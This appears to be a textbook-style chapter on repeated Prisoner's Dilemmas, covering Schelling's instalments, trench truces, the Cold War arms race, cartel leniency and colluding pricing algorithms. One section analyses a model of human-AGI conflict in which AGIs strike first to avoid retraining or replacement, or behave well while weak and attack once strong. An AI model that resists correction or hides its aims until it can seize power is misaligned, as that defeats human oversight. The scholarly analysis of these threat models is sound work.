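Players can sometimes split a risky single choice into several safer ones. Thomas Schelling gave an example in 1960 in which two parties each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever gives first has to trust the other to follow. If they divide the gifts into many small instalments, each can test the other's good faith without ever risking more than one instalment.

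Suppose the buyer and the dealer have to make one exchange at twenty times the normal stakes and then return to normal business. At δ = 0.9, cheating in the large exchange gains 40 points and loses only 18. They can instead split it into four monthly exchanges, each at five times the normal stakes, so that cheating in any one gains only 10. A player who cheats in the last of the four still loses the 18 points of normal business that would have followed. A player who cheats in the first also loses the other three large exchanges, for a total loss of about 37.5 points. Both players therefore do best by being honest throughout.

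Because they have to wait, honest exchange spread over four months is worth about 52 points to each of them, compared with 60 in a single month. But in a single month both would have cheated and received only 20 each.

The split works only because normal business follows it. If the two never dealt again after the fourth exchange, they would cheat in that one and, by backward induction, in the first three as well.

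The order of the pieces also matters. Two exchanges at ten times the normal stakes are not safe, because cheating in the second gains 20 points. An exchange at twelve times the stakes followed by one at eight is safe, but eight followed by twelve is not, because the last piece has the least future business after it. But a player who doesn't know whether to trust his partner would rather start with a small piece. If the partner cheats, cooperating in the first exchange loses him 12 points at twelve times the stakes and only 5 at five times. More pieces make it easier to keep both the first and the last one small.

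If no other business will follow, the players can keep shrinking the pieces without setting a last one. At δ = 0.9, each piece must be at least five-ninths as large as the one before it, so that the remaining pieces are always worth more than cheating on the current one.

Some decisions can't be split this way. A player can't reveal half of a secret if that half gives away the rest. A state that hands over its border forts one at a time may be unable to defend the others after giving up the second. Splitting a decision protects the players only if someone who cheats at one step gets no more than that step's share, and the early steps don't make one side strong enough to take everything later.

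### Trade between humans and AGI

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models a conflict between humans and AGIs whose goals differ from theirs as a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. It treats all humans as one player and all AGIs as the other.

| | AGIs ignore humans | AGIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore AGIs** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

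The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 multiplied by a thousand. A human attack includes shutting an AGI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AGI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Because an opponent who recovers could strike back, both sides have reason to make an attack permanent, which makes attacking a defection that ends the game.

Humans have a reason to attack because AI companies own their systems and want the most useful ones. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AGI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. An AGI that foresees its replacement has a reason to strike first. The model covers AGIs of moderate power, which could either defeat humanity or lose to it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would make the game a stag hunt or Chicken.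 They chose the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is the hardest of the three to escape.

The two sides can't solve the problem by signing a contract not to attack, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also don't think giving AGIs a right not to be deleted would be enough. In their illustration, such a right leaves an obedient AGI with 1,500 points and the humans who exploit it with 3,500. The AGI then prefers obeying to a war worth 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting it to ignoring it. But if an unanswered attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division of that total could give the AGI more than 1,000 and leave humans more than 3,000. Humans might also withdraw the right later, since honouring it makes them poorer.

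They propose that AGIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. An AGI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without a court, one such exchange would be a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If a court awards damages, cheating an honest partner earns 2 points instead of 5, and honesty becomes the dominant strategy. Courts can enforce these contracts because each is small.

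Schelling's instalments took away the chance to cheat on the whole twentyfold exchange at once, but with these small trades either side can still attack for 5,000 points in any round. Peace therefore depends on trade being worth more than that. At 3 points a round, trade yields more than 5,000 points after 1,667 rounds, and Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides then do best by continuing to trade.

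They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds were needed. This is true only if δ is extremely high. Endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ) points, which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.9, even endless trade is worth only 30 points. If a round lasted a day, both sides would have to value a gain a year from now at 80 per cent or more of the same gain today, after allowing for the chance that the relationship ends before then. A patient AGI may be able to do this, but it is a lot to expect if either side thinks war is likely anyway.

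Salib and Goldstein say their numbers are illustrative, and trade could bring far more than 3 points a round. At δ = 0.9 it would have to bring more than 500, a tenth of what a successful attack would seize. So the proposal depends on how large the yearly gains from trade are compared with the gains from an attack, rather than on the number of trades.

Even if trade is worth enough, the result is a stag hunt, as the article points out, because a side that expects an attack should attack too. If trade is worth only slightly more than 5,000 points, a side should trade only if it is almost certain of peace. If trade is worth 6,000, it needs to believe the chance of peace is at least one in two, and at 10,000, one in six is enough. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be very large, which would make trading the safer choice as well as the better one. They also think legal rights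 would help by showing AGIs that humans intend to cooperate.

Another assumption makes peace look more stable than it may be. In the model, a side that attacks receives 5,000 points in total, however much it has already earned from trade. The article's appendix gives a shorter example in which three rounds of trade are worth 12 points and a surprise attack is worth 10, so neither side attacks. But if an attacker could keep the 8 points it had earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the third would bring its total to 18. War would destroy some past gains, such as factories, but an AGI might keep the computing power and knowledge it had acquired. Each side would then weigh an attack against future trade alone, and a known last round would again lead to conflict. Salib and Goldstein say that their result requires an open-ended game.

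They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but we can learn little from either about partners who believe they could permanently remove each other.

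The main objection to the proposal is that trade would make AGIs more powerful. An AGI could spend its earnings on computing power, weapons or political influence until it no longer needed humans and could attack them at little risk. Humans might have been able to defeat it earlier, but by then they would have no hope of doing so.

Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model, AGIs of moderate power attack if they have no rights, so granting rights can only delay or prevent a conflict. They also expect trade to stay worthwhile long after AGIs surpass humans at every task. An AGI whose computing time is very valuable could gain by paying people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself. Once AGIs own property, humans can also use the law to threaten to take it away, for example if AGIs improve their own capabilities without human oversight. Humans could also invest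 in defences, since even an unreliable off switch would make an attack more dangerous for an AGI.

The first reply holds only if conflict is otherwise certain. If humans could have kept control, or if the original game was a stag hunt, giving AGIs time to grow stronger could lead to a conflict that humans can't survive and that might otherwise never have happened. Conflict can also start even before AGIs grow stronger. If both sides expect AGIs to be able to attack safely by a certain date, that date works like a known last round, and humans have a reason to attack before it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which humans choose between trusting an AGI and pre-empting it. Peace is an equilibrium if the AGI would lose by fighting. If it would gain, the only equilibrium is conflict, because humans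 foresee the attack and act first.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore restrict how AGIs can increase their power, and would grant them rights early, while they are still weak. Humans would be making a sacrifice by giving up control over systems they could easily dominate, which would make the grant a believable sign of their intentions. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a more gradual method, in which humans extend rights and relax constraints as each side shows it is trustworthy. This is Schelling's method of small instalments, and it limits what humans can lose at each early step.

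But the selfish dealer in the finite game also behaved well until near the end, because an early defection would have revealed his plans. An AGI that intended to attack once it was strong enough would have the same reason to keep its contracts while it was weak. Its good conduct would be evidence about its intentions only if it had passed up a chance to gain by cheating.

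## Two historical tests: trench truces and the Cold War arms race

A theorist can assign any payoffs to the buyer and the dealer in Hofstadter's forest, but anyone who applies the model to real soldiers or governments has to show what they wanted, what they could see and what they expected to happen next. Scholars have tried to do this for the informal truces on the Western Front in the First World War and for the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

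### Live and let live

In *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980), the British sociologist Tony Ashworth used diaries, letters and memoirs from almost all of the 57 British divisions to reconstruct how enemies in the trenches limited the harm they did each other. According to the publisher's synopsis of a later edition, most soldiers spent 90 per cent of their combat time in small battles, where they had choices that large battles didn't allow.

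Some truces covered everything, and others only certain hours, places or weapons. By November 1914 both sides were leaving each other's ration parties alone after dark. In one sector, eight to nine in the morning was for "private business", and flags marked places where snipers would not shoot. Commanders court-martialled several soldiers over open truces and punished whole battalions, so the men turned to unspoken arrangements. One British gun fired at the same spot at seven every evening, so reliably that some Germans crawled out to watch the shell burst. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Conspiring with the Enemy and Cooperating in Warfare* describes such timed shelling as a way to let the other side avoid it. Another unit kept a coil of German wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no-man's-land.

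Both sides also showed that they could do worse. German snipers fired at the wall of a cottage until they had cut a hole in it. If the British fired rifle grenades, the Germans fired back three for each one. Once, German shells landed during a quiet spell, while men from both sides were standing in the open. A German climbed up and shouted an apology, blaming "that damned Prussian artillery".

Truces were common but not the normal state of the front. Ashworth estimated from regimental and other archives that they existed about a quarter of the time.

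### Axelrod's explanation

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod applied the ideas from his computer tournaments to Ashworth's history. His players are the small units, usually battalions of about a thousand men, that faced each other across 100 to 400 yards of ground. Each can shoot to kill or shoot to miss. Weakening the enemy would help a unit survive if its commanders later ordered a major battle there, so he reasons that shooting to kill was better in the short run whatever the other side did. This gives T > R and P > S. Both units preferred mutual restraint to equal losses for little gain, so R > P.

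Units that met only once would therefore shoot to kill. But these units faced each other for long periods with no known last day, and either could retaliate if attacked. Axelrod set out to explain how the truces began and lasted, why they broke down towards the end of the war, and why other wars had so few.

In his account, truces often began when both sides happened to stop firing together, at mealtimes or in heavy rain, and neither resumed. Neighbouring units then copied them. The truces lasted because each side could retaliate, and because battalions explained the local rules to their replacements. A battalion changed places with another about every eight days, so without these briefings each new pair would have had to establish a new truce.

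The trench truces ended when commanders ordered frequent raids, in which ten to two hundred men attacked an enemy trench to kill or capture the men in it. Headquarters couldn't tell whether a rifleman was missing on purpose, but it could check a raid, since a successful one produced prisoners and a failed one produced casualties. The enemy also answered each raid with raids of its own. In other wars, when armies are on the move, the same small units seldom face each other for long.

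The raids are Axelrod's best evidence. The British command started them mainly to show the French that it was doing its share, but they unintentionally changed one condition of the game, and the truces collapsed. However, the battalions were ordered to attack. Axelrod himself writes that they lost their freedom of action, which means they were no longer choosing between cooperation and defection. Soldiers who had held back simply because they preferred not to fight would have stopped holding back too.

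### Whether shooting was in a soldier's interest

Gelman (2008), in *Methodology as ideology*, denies that the soldiers were generally in a Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated or not. He argues that holding fire immediately reduced a soldier's own risk, because shooting revealed his position, and that he personally gained almost nothing from one more enemy casualty. If that is right, R is greater than T, and soldiers needed no threat of later retaliation to hold fire. Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner’s Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005) had endorsed an earlier statement of his objection. Writing for Good Authority, a political science site, Gelman notes that Joanne Gowa made the point in her 1986 review of Axelrod's book.

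The disagreement is partly about who the player is. Killing an enemy soldier slightly improves the chances of a thousand men in some later battle, but the man who fires takes most of the immediate risk. A battalion might therefore prefer T to R while nearly every soldier in it prefers R to T. Axelrod treated the battalion as the player because it could control its men and because the enemy could hold it responsible for attacks from its trenches. But Ashworth describes hotheads whom the other soldiers couldn't always restrain, so the battalion's control was incomplete.

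How units behaved just before leaving a sector for good could help decide between the two accounts. A selfish battalion in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma should shoot to kill on its last day, because the retaliation will fall on somebody else. Soldiers who were protecting themselves should stay quiet until the end. Axelrod reports that outgoing units briefed their replacements, which seems to be evidence against the Prisoner's Dilemma account, but a battalion that was only swapping with the one behind it would soon be back. He doesn't separate these swaps from the last handover before a long move, which is the one that would test the two accounts.

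### Northcott and Alexandrova's critique

In *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, Northcott and Alexandrova (2015) treat a Prisoner's Dilemma explanation as the causal claim that the structure of the situation and the players' rationality together produced the outcome, so that changing either would have changed it. They examine the trench truces because they consider them the most famous detailed application of the model and arguably the best.

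They accept that many details are consistent with Axelrod's account, but point out that the details are presumably consistent with the law of gravity too. Other details don't fit. Two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating should never defect, but breaches were common even before the raids. Retaliation was often threefold, and soldiers had to find ways to stop it escalating. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about*, also argues that occasional attacks followed by limited retaliation contradict the usual tit-for-tat reading. The truces also grew stronger as they became rituals and as soldiers came to feel that breaking them was wrong. Axelrod describes both developments but admits that his theory hadn't included them. He suggests that the moral feelings changed the payoffs, and if so, the soldiers may have ended up playing a different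 game.

These objections count against tit for tat more than against repeated games in general. Grim trigger punishes far more harshly than three for one, and the firms in Green and Porter's model sometimes fight price wars because they can't observe each other perfectly. Someone could build a model of the trenches with errors and limited punishments. Northcott and Alexandrova reply that nobody has, although theorists have had much better tools since the 1980s, and that an explanation nobody has worked out can't be credited with explaining the facts.

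The objection based on the one-quarter estimate is harder to answer. Most of the front was not under truce at any given time, even before the raids increased, and the model doesn't explain why some sectors were quiet and others weren't. Axelrod's answer about other wars doesn't explain this either, because the trench lines barely moved anywhere along the front. Nor does the folk theorem, which allows both truces and constant fighting between patient players.

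Ashworth can account for much of it. Truces occurred overwhelmingly between non-elite units, because elite and ordinary units had different attitudes and incentives. He attributes many breaches to the artillery, which had less to fear from retaliation than the infantry. Many truces ended, he finds, because of tension between front-line soldiers and other troops, or because of tunnelling under enemy trenches. He also describes a tactic that a game with two players and two moves each can't represent. Infantry under shellfire would ask their own gunners to shell the enemy's infantry, who then pressed the enemy's gunners to stop. This worked better than shelling the distant guns.

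Ashworth and the soldiers treated reciprocity as too obvious to need much discussion. One soldier's short story shows that the writer understood exactly why raids destroyed truces, decades before anyone had named the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the story, a British headquarters wants a prisoner or a corpse and orders a raid. A British soldier crosses over with a stray German dog and offers it, with some money, to any German who will volunteer as a prisoner. The Germans refuse, but hand over a newly dead comrade on condition that the British call off the raid and bury him decently. Headquarters gets its corpse and records a raid.

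Northcott and Alexandrova argue that the model wasn't useful even as a heuristic, or guide to what to look for, in studying the truces. Axelrod quotes soldiers who reasoned about retaliation as evidence that they were playing his game. But if the soldiers and their historian already understood reciprocity, the model didn't lead anyone to discover it. It also drew attention away from how truces started, how soldiers contained breaches, and why most sectors had no truce, which anyone hoping to encourage cooperation elsewhere would need to know. Northcott and Alexandrova accept that the model has helped in other cases, such as research on entrepreneurs and their investors.

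They answer the defence from laboratory experiments in two ways. They say that most of the experiments vary things the model leaves out, such as friendship or the labels on the choices, and so show that the model needs supplementing. They also say that even a clear laboratory result may not carry over to banks or armies. The first objection is fair for single rounds but much less so for repeated games. Dal Bó varied the chance of another round and the payoffs, which are both parts of the model, and cooperation changed in the predicted direction. The second objection still holds, because a battalion, unlike Dal Bó's students, had to guess where a shell had come from and whether anyone had meant it.

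Northcott and Alexandrova consider two more defences of the model. Defenders of revealed preference say that it doesn't matter what the soldiers thought. Northcott and Alexandrova answer that the model must then at least get the choices right, and that leaving out fear and trust would discard most of Ashworth's explanation. Others say that the model shows what the soldiers ought to have done. That advice is good only if the soldiers were in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which is the point in dispute.

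One case can't prove that the model never explains anything. They add that a search of the journal archive JSTOR finds almost 16,000 articles on the dilemma since 1960, very few of which examine a particular real event closely. They also note that biologists reviewing supposed cases among animals accepted only one, in a virus. Axelrod expected the trench example to illustrate his theory, not to convince anyone, because he had picked it from a huge number of historical events, but textbooks have given it more weight than he did.

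### Four models of one arms race

The Cold War arms race is harder to judge than the trench truces because no researcher could interview both sides while it was going on. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, writes that the most common game-theoretic model of it is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which building weapons counts as defection.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) starts from a different problem, which is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, even if it has no wish to attack. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but any navy able to do that could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. The security dilemma doesn't require T > R, so it can set off an arms race even in a stag hunt, where both states would most like to disarm together.

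Jervis gives most weight to S, the sucker's payoff. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a state should cooperate if it is more than one-third sure that the other will too. If S falls from 0 to −9, it has to be at least five-sixths sure. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding, while one that can't has to act on the first ambiguous sign. The two sides in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb disagreed about S. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters expected catastrophe.

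A 1903 British army memorandum quoted by Jervis shows how hard it is to tell which game two governments are playing. It compared the outcomes of building a railway towards the Persian border with Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would have spent a lot of money to be "no better off than we are at present". So P > S for Britain and, since neither had yet built, R > P. But the author never considered an agreement that neither would build, so the memorandum doesn't show whether Britain preferred R or T, and it fits a Prisoner's Dilemma and a stag hunt equally well.

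Plous tried to measure this missing preference in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985) by surveying the United States Senate and a group standing in for the Soviet political elite, and by reviewing both governments' public declarations. For the 1993 article, Plous added surveys of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset, whose members estimated what American and Soviet leaders wanted. Plous accepted that the superpowers' preferences resembled a Prisoner's Dilemma for much of the Cold War, but concluded that a "Perceptual Dilemma" had come to fit better. In this game, each side most wants mutual reductions and least wants to disarm while the other arms, but believes that the other would most like to be the only one armed.

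Both sides then have the preferences of a stag hunt, but each thinks the other has those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each expects the other to arm whatever happens, so it arms too, to get 1 point instead of 0. Both want the 5 points from mutual cooperation, but each sees the other building missiles, which seems to confirm its belief.

The evidence for these preferences is suggestive at best. Senators, and governments making public declarations, have good reasons to say they favour mutual disarmament whether or not they do. Australian and Israeli legislators had less to gain by flattering either superpower, but they were guessing from outside at what the leaders wanted. Neither survey could show what Soviet leaders would have done if they had been certain that the United States would disarm.

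*Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987) reports an experiment on what would follow if the arms race was a Perceptual Dilemma rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. Subjects kept competing in both games when they faced a strategy that maintained the status quo. A strategy of disarmament initiatives produced significantly more cooperation in the Perceptual Dilemma than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Plous therefore recommends a clear series of initiatives with a time limit. But the experimenter assigned the payoffs, so the result can't show which payoffs the superpowers had.

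Costanza (1984), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps*, reviews another possible model, the dollar auction, in which the two highest bidders both pay but only the highest gets the dollar. Someone who has bid 80 cents against a rival's 90 can accept a loss of 80 cents or bid a dollar and break even. The rival then does better to bid $1.10 than to lose 90 cents, and so on past any sensible price. In this model, an arms race continues because of the position that earlier spending has put each side in, a factor absent from the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

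### Building weapons and using them

The Cold War met most of the conditions for a repeated game, at least in weapons building. Both governments set military budgets each year, and a few hundred extra missiles on one side didn't stop the other from responding in its next budget. From the early 1960s each had satellites that could photograph the other's missile silos. If each round is a year and δ is 0.9, the six-round delay that cooperation can survive is six years, and large weapons programmes were hard to hide for that long.

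Treaties made it easier for each side to tell what the other had done in each round. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites, set up a commission for complaints, and let either side withdraw on six months' notice. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that broke the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also let each side send inspectors to the other's sites. The United States never ratified the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, signed in 1979, and no court could have enforced its limits, but for years each government broadly kept to them on the understanding that the other would too.

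Cooperation was weaker where neither side could check the other's compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing it. The expansion looks like defection by a player who expects no response, but Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later moved to the United States, said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too, as one would expect from Plous's model.

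A first strike was different. A government that destroyed its rival's forces would have had no later round to fear, and one that failed would have suffered retaliation within hours. The submarines and missiles that would survive an attack deterred a first strike, rather than the prospect of losing future cooperation. They reduced the payoff for attacking (T) below the payoff for mutual restraint (R) within a single round, so the absence of nuclear war is not evidence that repetition sustains cooperation.

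Secure retaliation didn't remove all the danger. If striking first would destroy even some of the enemy's missiles, a government sure it will be attacked still does better to strike first. Jervis (1988) warns that leaders deep in a conflict may come to see war as inevitable, and a first strike as the only way to limit the destruction. They would then be in a stag hunt with a disastrous S, where a false alarm could be enough to trigger a first strike.

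A modeller also can't assume that leaders would weigh such a choice as the theory says. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of online survey experiments, begun in 2019, about using nuclear weapons in a hypothetical war with Iran. Answers depended heavily on the context and the respondent, and the researchers warn against assuming that decision-makers share a standard model of rationality. The respondents weren't heads of government, but no data exist on how heads of government behave over many nuclear wars.

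### What a good fit would require

A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can fit the history of the arms race, but so can rival models. The models differ in their predictions of what a government would do in situations that seldom arose.

| Model | Would a government arm if it were sure the other would not? | What could stop the race |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes, if it could escape a later response | Detection and a credible response |
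| Stag hunt with mistaken beliefs | No | Evidence of what the other side wants |
| Deadlock | Yes | A change in what one side wants |
| Dollar auction | Yes, if one more step might win | A limit that both accept |

Private records of how leaders ranked the outcomes would help to tell these models apart. A modeller who knows only that both sides armed infers the payoffs from that behaviour and then uses them to explain the same behaviour. *Deterrence and the Arms Race* describes a similar temptation to cite fear of retaliation as the reason whenever two nuclear powers stop short of a confrontation.

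One-sided restraint offers a partial test. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to join it. The United States kept testing throughout the moratorium, which lasted until early 1987, and said it needed tests for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. At least over testing, the American response looks more like Deadlock than a misunderstanding. In September 1991 the United States announced that it would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and eight days later the Soviet Union promised similar steps. This is roughly what Plous would have predicted, but by then the Soviet Union was collapsing and both governments worried about who would control its weapons. The two superpowers may also have been playing different games over different weapons, in which case no single model fits the whole race.

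The model would have stronger support if it correctly predicted differences between cases before anyone had looked at the outcomes. For the trenches, a modeller could use unit records to estimate how long each pair of battalions expected to face each other and how well each could identify who had fired, and then predict which sectors were quiet. If those predictions were no more accurate than ones based only on which units were elite, the repeated game would add little to Ashworth's account.

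## Costs to the other player and to outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on someone other than the chooser. Every Prisoner's Dilemma contains one. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 points and costs the other player 3. If the other player is defecting too, he gains 1 point and costs the other 4. In a repeated game, retaliation can make him bear some of that cost later. A court or a government can make him bear it even if the game is played only once. The players' choices may also affect people who aren't in the game, and those people may be better off if the players fail to cooperate.

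### Making the defector pay

Suppose an authority fines a player every time he defects. The fine lowers T and P but leaves R and S unchanged.

| Fine | T | R | P | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | Chicken |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 | Cooperation is dominant |

A fine below 1 doesn't change what either player should do. A fine between 1 and 2 turns the game into Chicken, because a player still gains by defecting against a cooperator but loses by defecting against a defector. One player may then cooperate while the other defects, pays the fine and still comes out ahead. With a fine above 2, cooperation is dominant, and the authority collects nothing because nobody defects.

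Economists call a charge equal to the harm a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. Here the tax for defecting on a cooperator would be 3, which is more than enough to deter it. The authority only needs to know how much harm a defection does, not how much the defector gains. If defecting gained someone 4 points and took 3 from the other player, they would pay the tax and defect, and the pair's total would be higher.

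The authority also has to find out who defected. If it catches one defection in four, the fine has to exceed 8 points to deter a player who would gain 2 by defecting, and the player must be able to pay it.

Under a liability rule, the defector pays damages to his victim instead of a fine to the state. With damages of 2.5, when one player defects on a cooperator, both end up with 2.5 points. If both defect, their claims cancel out and each keeps 1. The thresholds are still 1 and 2, but victims now have a reason to report defections, so the authority needs fewer inspectors. However, the rule works only if the victim knows who harmed him, can prove it, and has lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

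The players may also solve the problem by paying each other, an approach that economists associate with Ronald Coase. If each promises the other 2.5 points for cooperating, the payoffs are the same as with damages. If only the dealer in Hofstadter's forest promises to pay 2.5 points for a full bag, the buyer will leave one and the dealer won't, but each still ends up with 2.5 points instead of 1.

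Side payments require promises that the players can enforce, and few enough people to make bargaining practical. Bargaining is least practical when a choice costs millions of people a little each, as when firms agree to raise the price of bread. The players also need to know what each of them is allowed to do if there is no deal. If a player can demand payment for not defecting, he has a reason to threaten harm he wouldn't otherwise do.

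### When cooperation harms outsiders

Suppose mutual cooperation costs people outside the game 5 points in all, and the other outcomes cost them nothing.

| Outcome | Players' total | Cost to outsiders | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| One defects | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The two players still gain 4 points between them by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but total welfare falls from 2 to 1. Mutual defection is better for society than mutual cooperation whenever the cost to outsiders is above 4. Total welfare is highest when only one player defects, though the cooperator gets nothing.

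If cooperation harms outsiders, so does anything that helps the players cooperate, such as a binding contract or the prospect of future dealings. The usual remedies for the dilemma therefore need a check on who else cooperation would affect.

Cooperation between the players can harm outsiders. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the story, the police have arrested two suspects for robbing a bank. If the suspects are guilty, cooperating with each other by staying silent puts two bank robbers back on the street sooner. Readers tend to hope that the suspects will stay silent, because the payoff table leaves out the bank and its customers.

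The argument for confessing doesn't depend on guilt. Two innocent suspects with the same payoffs would also confess, and their mutual defection would harm the public because the real robbers would stay free. The payoff table alone can't show whether the prosecutor's offer serves the public.

In price-fixing, the players are firms and the outsiders are their customers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulates a market with four sellers, each of which pays 1.00 to make a unit. The one-shot equilibrium price is 1.33, and a single owner of all four firms would charge 2.05. At the higher price, each seller earns 0.20 a round instead of 0.08. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, its profit rises to 0.34, so it has a reason to defect. Lee's demand formula implies that raising the price from 1.33 to 2.05 earns the four sellers about 0.48 more in total and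 costs their customers about 0.66. Competition authorities therefore try to prevent firms from cooperating on price.

In an arms race, or a race to build advanced AI, outsiders may suffer much of the harm from mutual defection, which strengthens the case for cooperation.

### Making cartel members confess

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices up. Its members usually face each other for years, so the threat of a price war can keep them colluding. An authority can weaken the cartel by fining collusion, which lowers R. If the expected fine is φ points a round, grim trigger sustains collusion only if δ is at least (2 + φ)/4. At δ = 0.75, an expected fine of just over 1 point a round is enough to end the collusion, although it takes away only about half of what the members gain by colluding.

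The expected fine depends on the chance of conviction. If the authority can prove only one round of collusion in ten, it has to charge more than 10 points for that round to deter collusion. Connor and Miller (2018), in *Predictability of DOJ Cartel Fines*, examined American fines on companies in international cartels between 1996 and early 2010. Fines rose with the economic harm a cartel had done, but they didn't follow the chance of detection and conviction as they should under deterrence theory.

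Leniency programmes take a different approach, promising to spare the first member that confesses. Suppose a conviction brings each of two firms a fine of 10, and the authority has a 20 per cent chance of convicting them without a confession. If there is no leniency, a firm that stays silent expects to pay 2 as long as the other does the same, while a firm that confesses pays 10. Neither has a reason to confess. If the first to confess pays nothing, and each has an even chance of being first when both try, the payoffs become:

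| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | −2, −2 | −10, 0 |
| **Confess** | 0, −10 | −5, −5 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma that the authority has created on purpose. Confessing is dominant, although both firms would rather stay silent together.

The table leaves out the cartel's future profits. Suppose a surviving cartel would be worth another 10 points to each member, and a confession or conviction would end it. Mutual silence is then worth −2 + 0.8 × 10 = 6, more than the 0 that a firm gets by confessing alone. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which a firm should stay silent if it thinks the other is more than about 45 per cent likely to do the same. If an investigation raises the chance of conviction to 60 per cent, mutual silence is worth only −6 + 0.4 × 10 = −2, and confessing is dominant again. Leniency should therefore work best against cartels that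 are already under investigation or have little future profit to lose.

American experience is consistent with this. Leslie Marx, Claudio Mezzetti and Robert Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80 to 90 per cent of leniency applications to the Department of Justice came after it had opened an investigation. Scott Hammond, a department official, said in a 2001 speech that applications rose more than tenfold after the department expanded its leniency programme in 1993. But a rise in applications doesn't show that there are fewer cartels, because some applicants may only be confessing to what investigators were about to prove.

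Researchers cannot count the cartels that stay hidden, so they infer deterrence from the ones that authorities discover. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, modelled how discoveries should change when a leniency programme improves. They should jump at first because detection is better, then fall below their old level because fewer cartels are forming. American cases over 20 years fit both predictions. This is reasonable evidence that the 1993 American reform worked, but it comes from one reform in one country, and other changes in enforcement could have contributed. Steffen Brenner studied the European Commission's 1996 programme and found no evidence that it made collusion harder, though his data ended in 2003, soon after the Commission revised the programme.

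In laboratory experiments, leniency generally reduces the number of cartels that form, but in some experiments the remaining cartels charged higher prices. One possible reason is that only the most stable groups still collude. Another is that members can threaten to report anyone who undercuts the agreed price, which is a harsher punishment than a price war. Firms that compete in several markets can also retaliate in one for a confession in another.

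### Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

Leniency works only if somebody knows of an agreement and can confess to it. Some pricing programs may keep prices high without one.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested this in a simulated market, mainly with two sellers. Each seller was a program that learned by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. It kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each price, given the prices both sellers had recently charged. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried a random one, and updated one entry in the table after each round. The programs couldn't communicate and started with no knowledge of the market.

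The two sellers settled on prices well above the one-shot equilibrium and somewhat below the monopoly price. If one undercut the other, both charged less for a while and gradually returned to the old price. This punishment is milder than grim trigger, but it also deters undercutting. Prices also stayed high with three or four sellers, though less so.

Calvano and colleagues stress the punishments because programs could also arrive at high prices by mistake. In an earlier experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, programs with no memory and no concern for later rounds restricted output even more than far-sighted ones did. Without memory, those programs couldn't have punished anyone, so they had probably failed to learn that selling more would be more profitable.

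The Q-learning programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although they began raising prices much earlier. A shop that changed its price once a day would take more than 270 years to complete 100,000 rounds.

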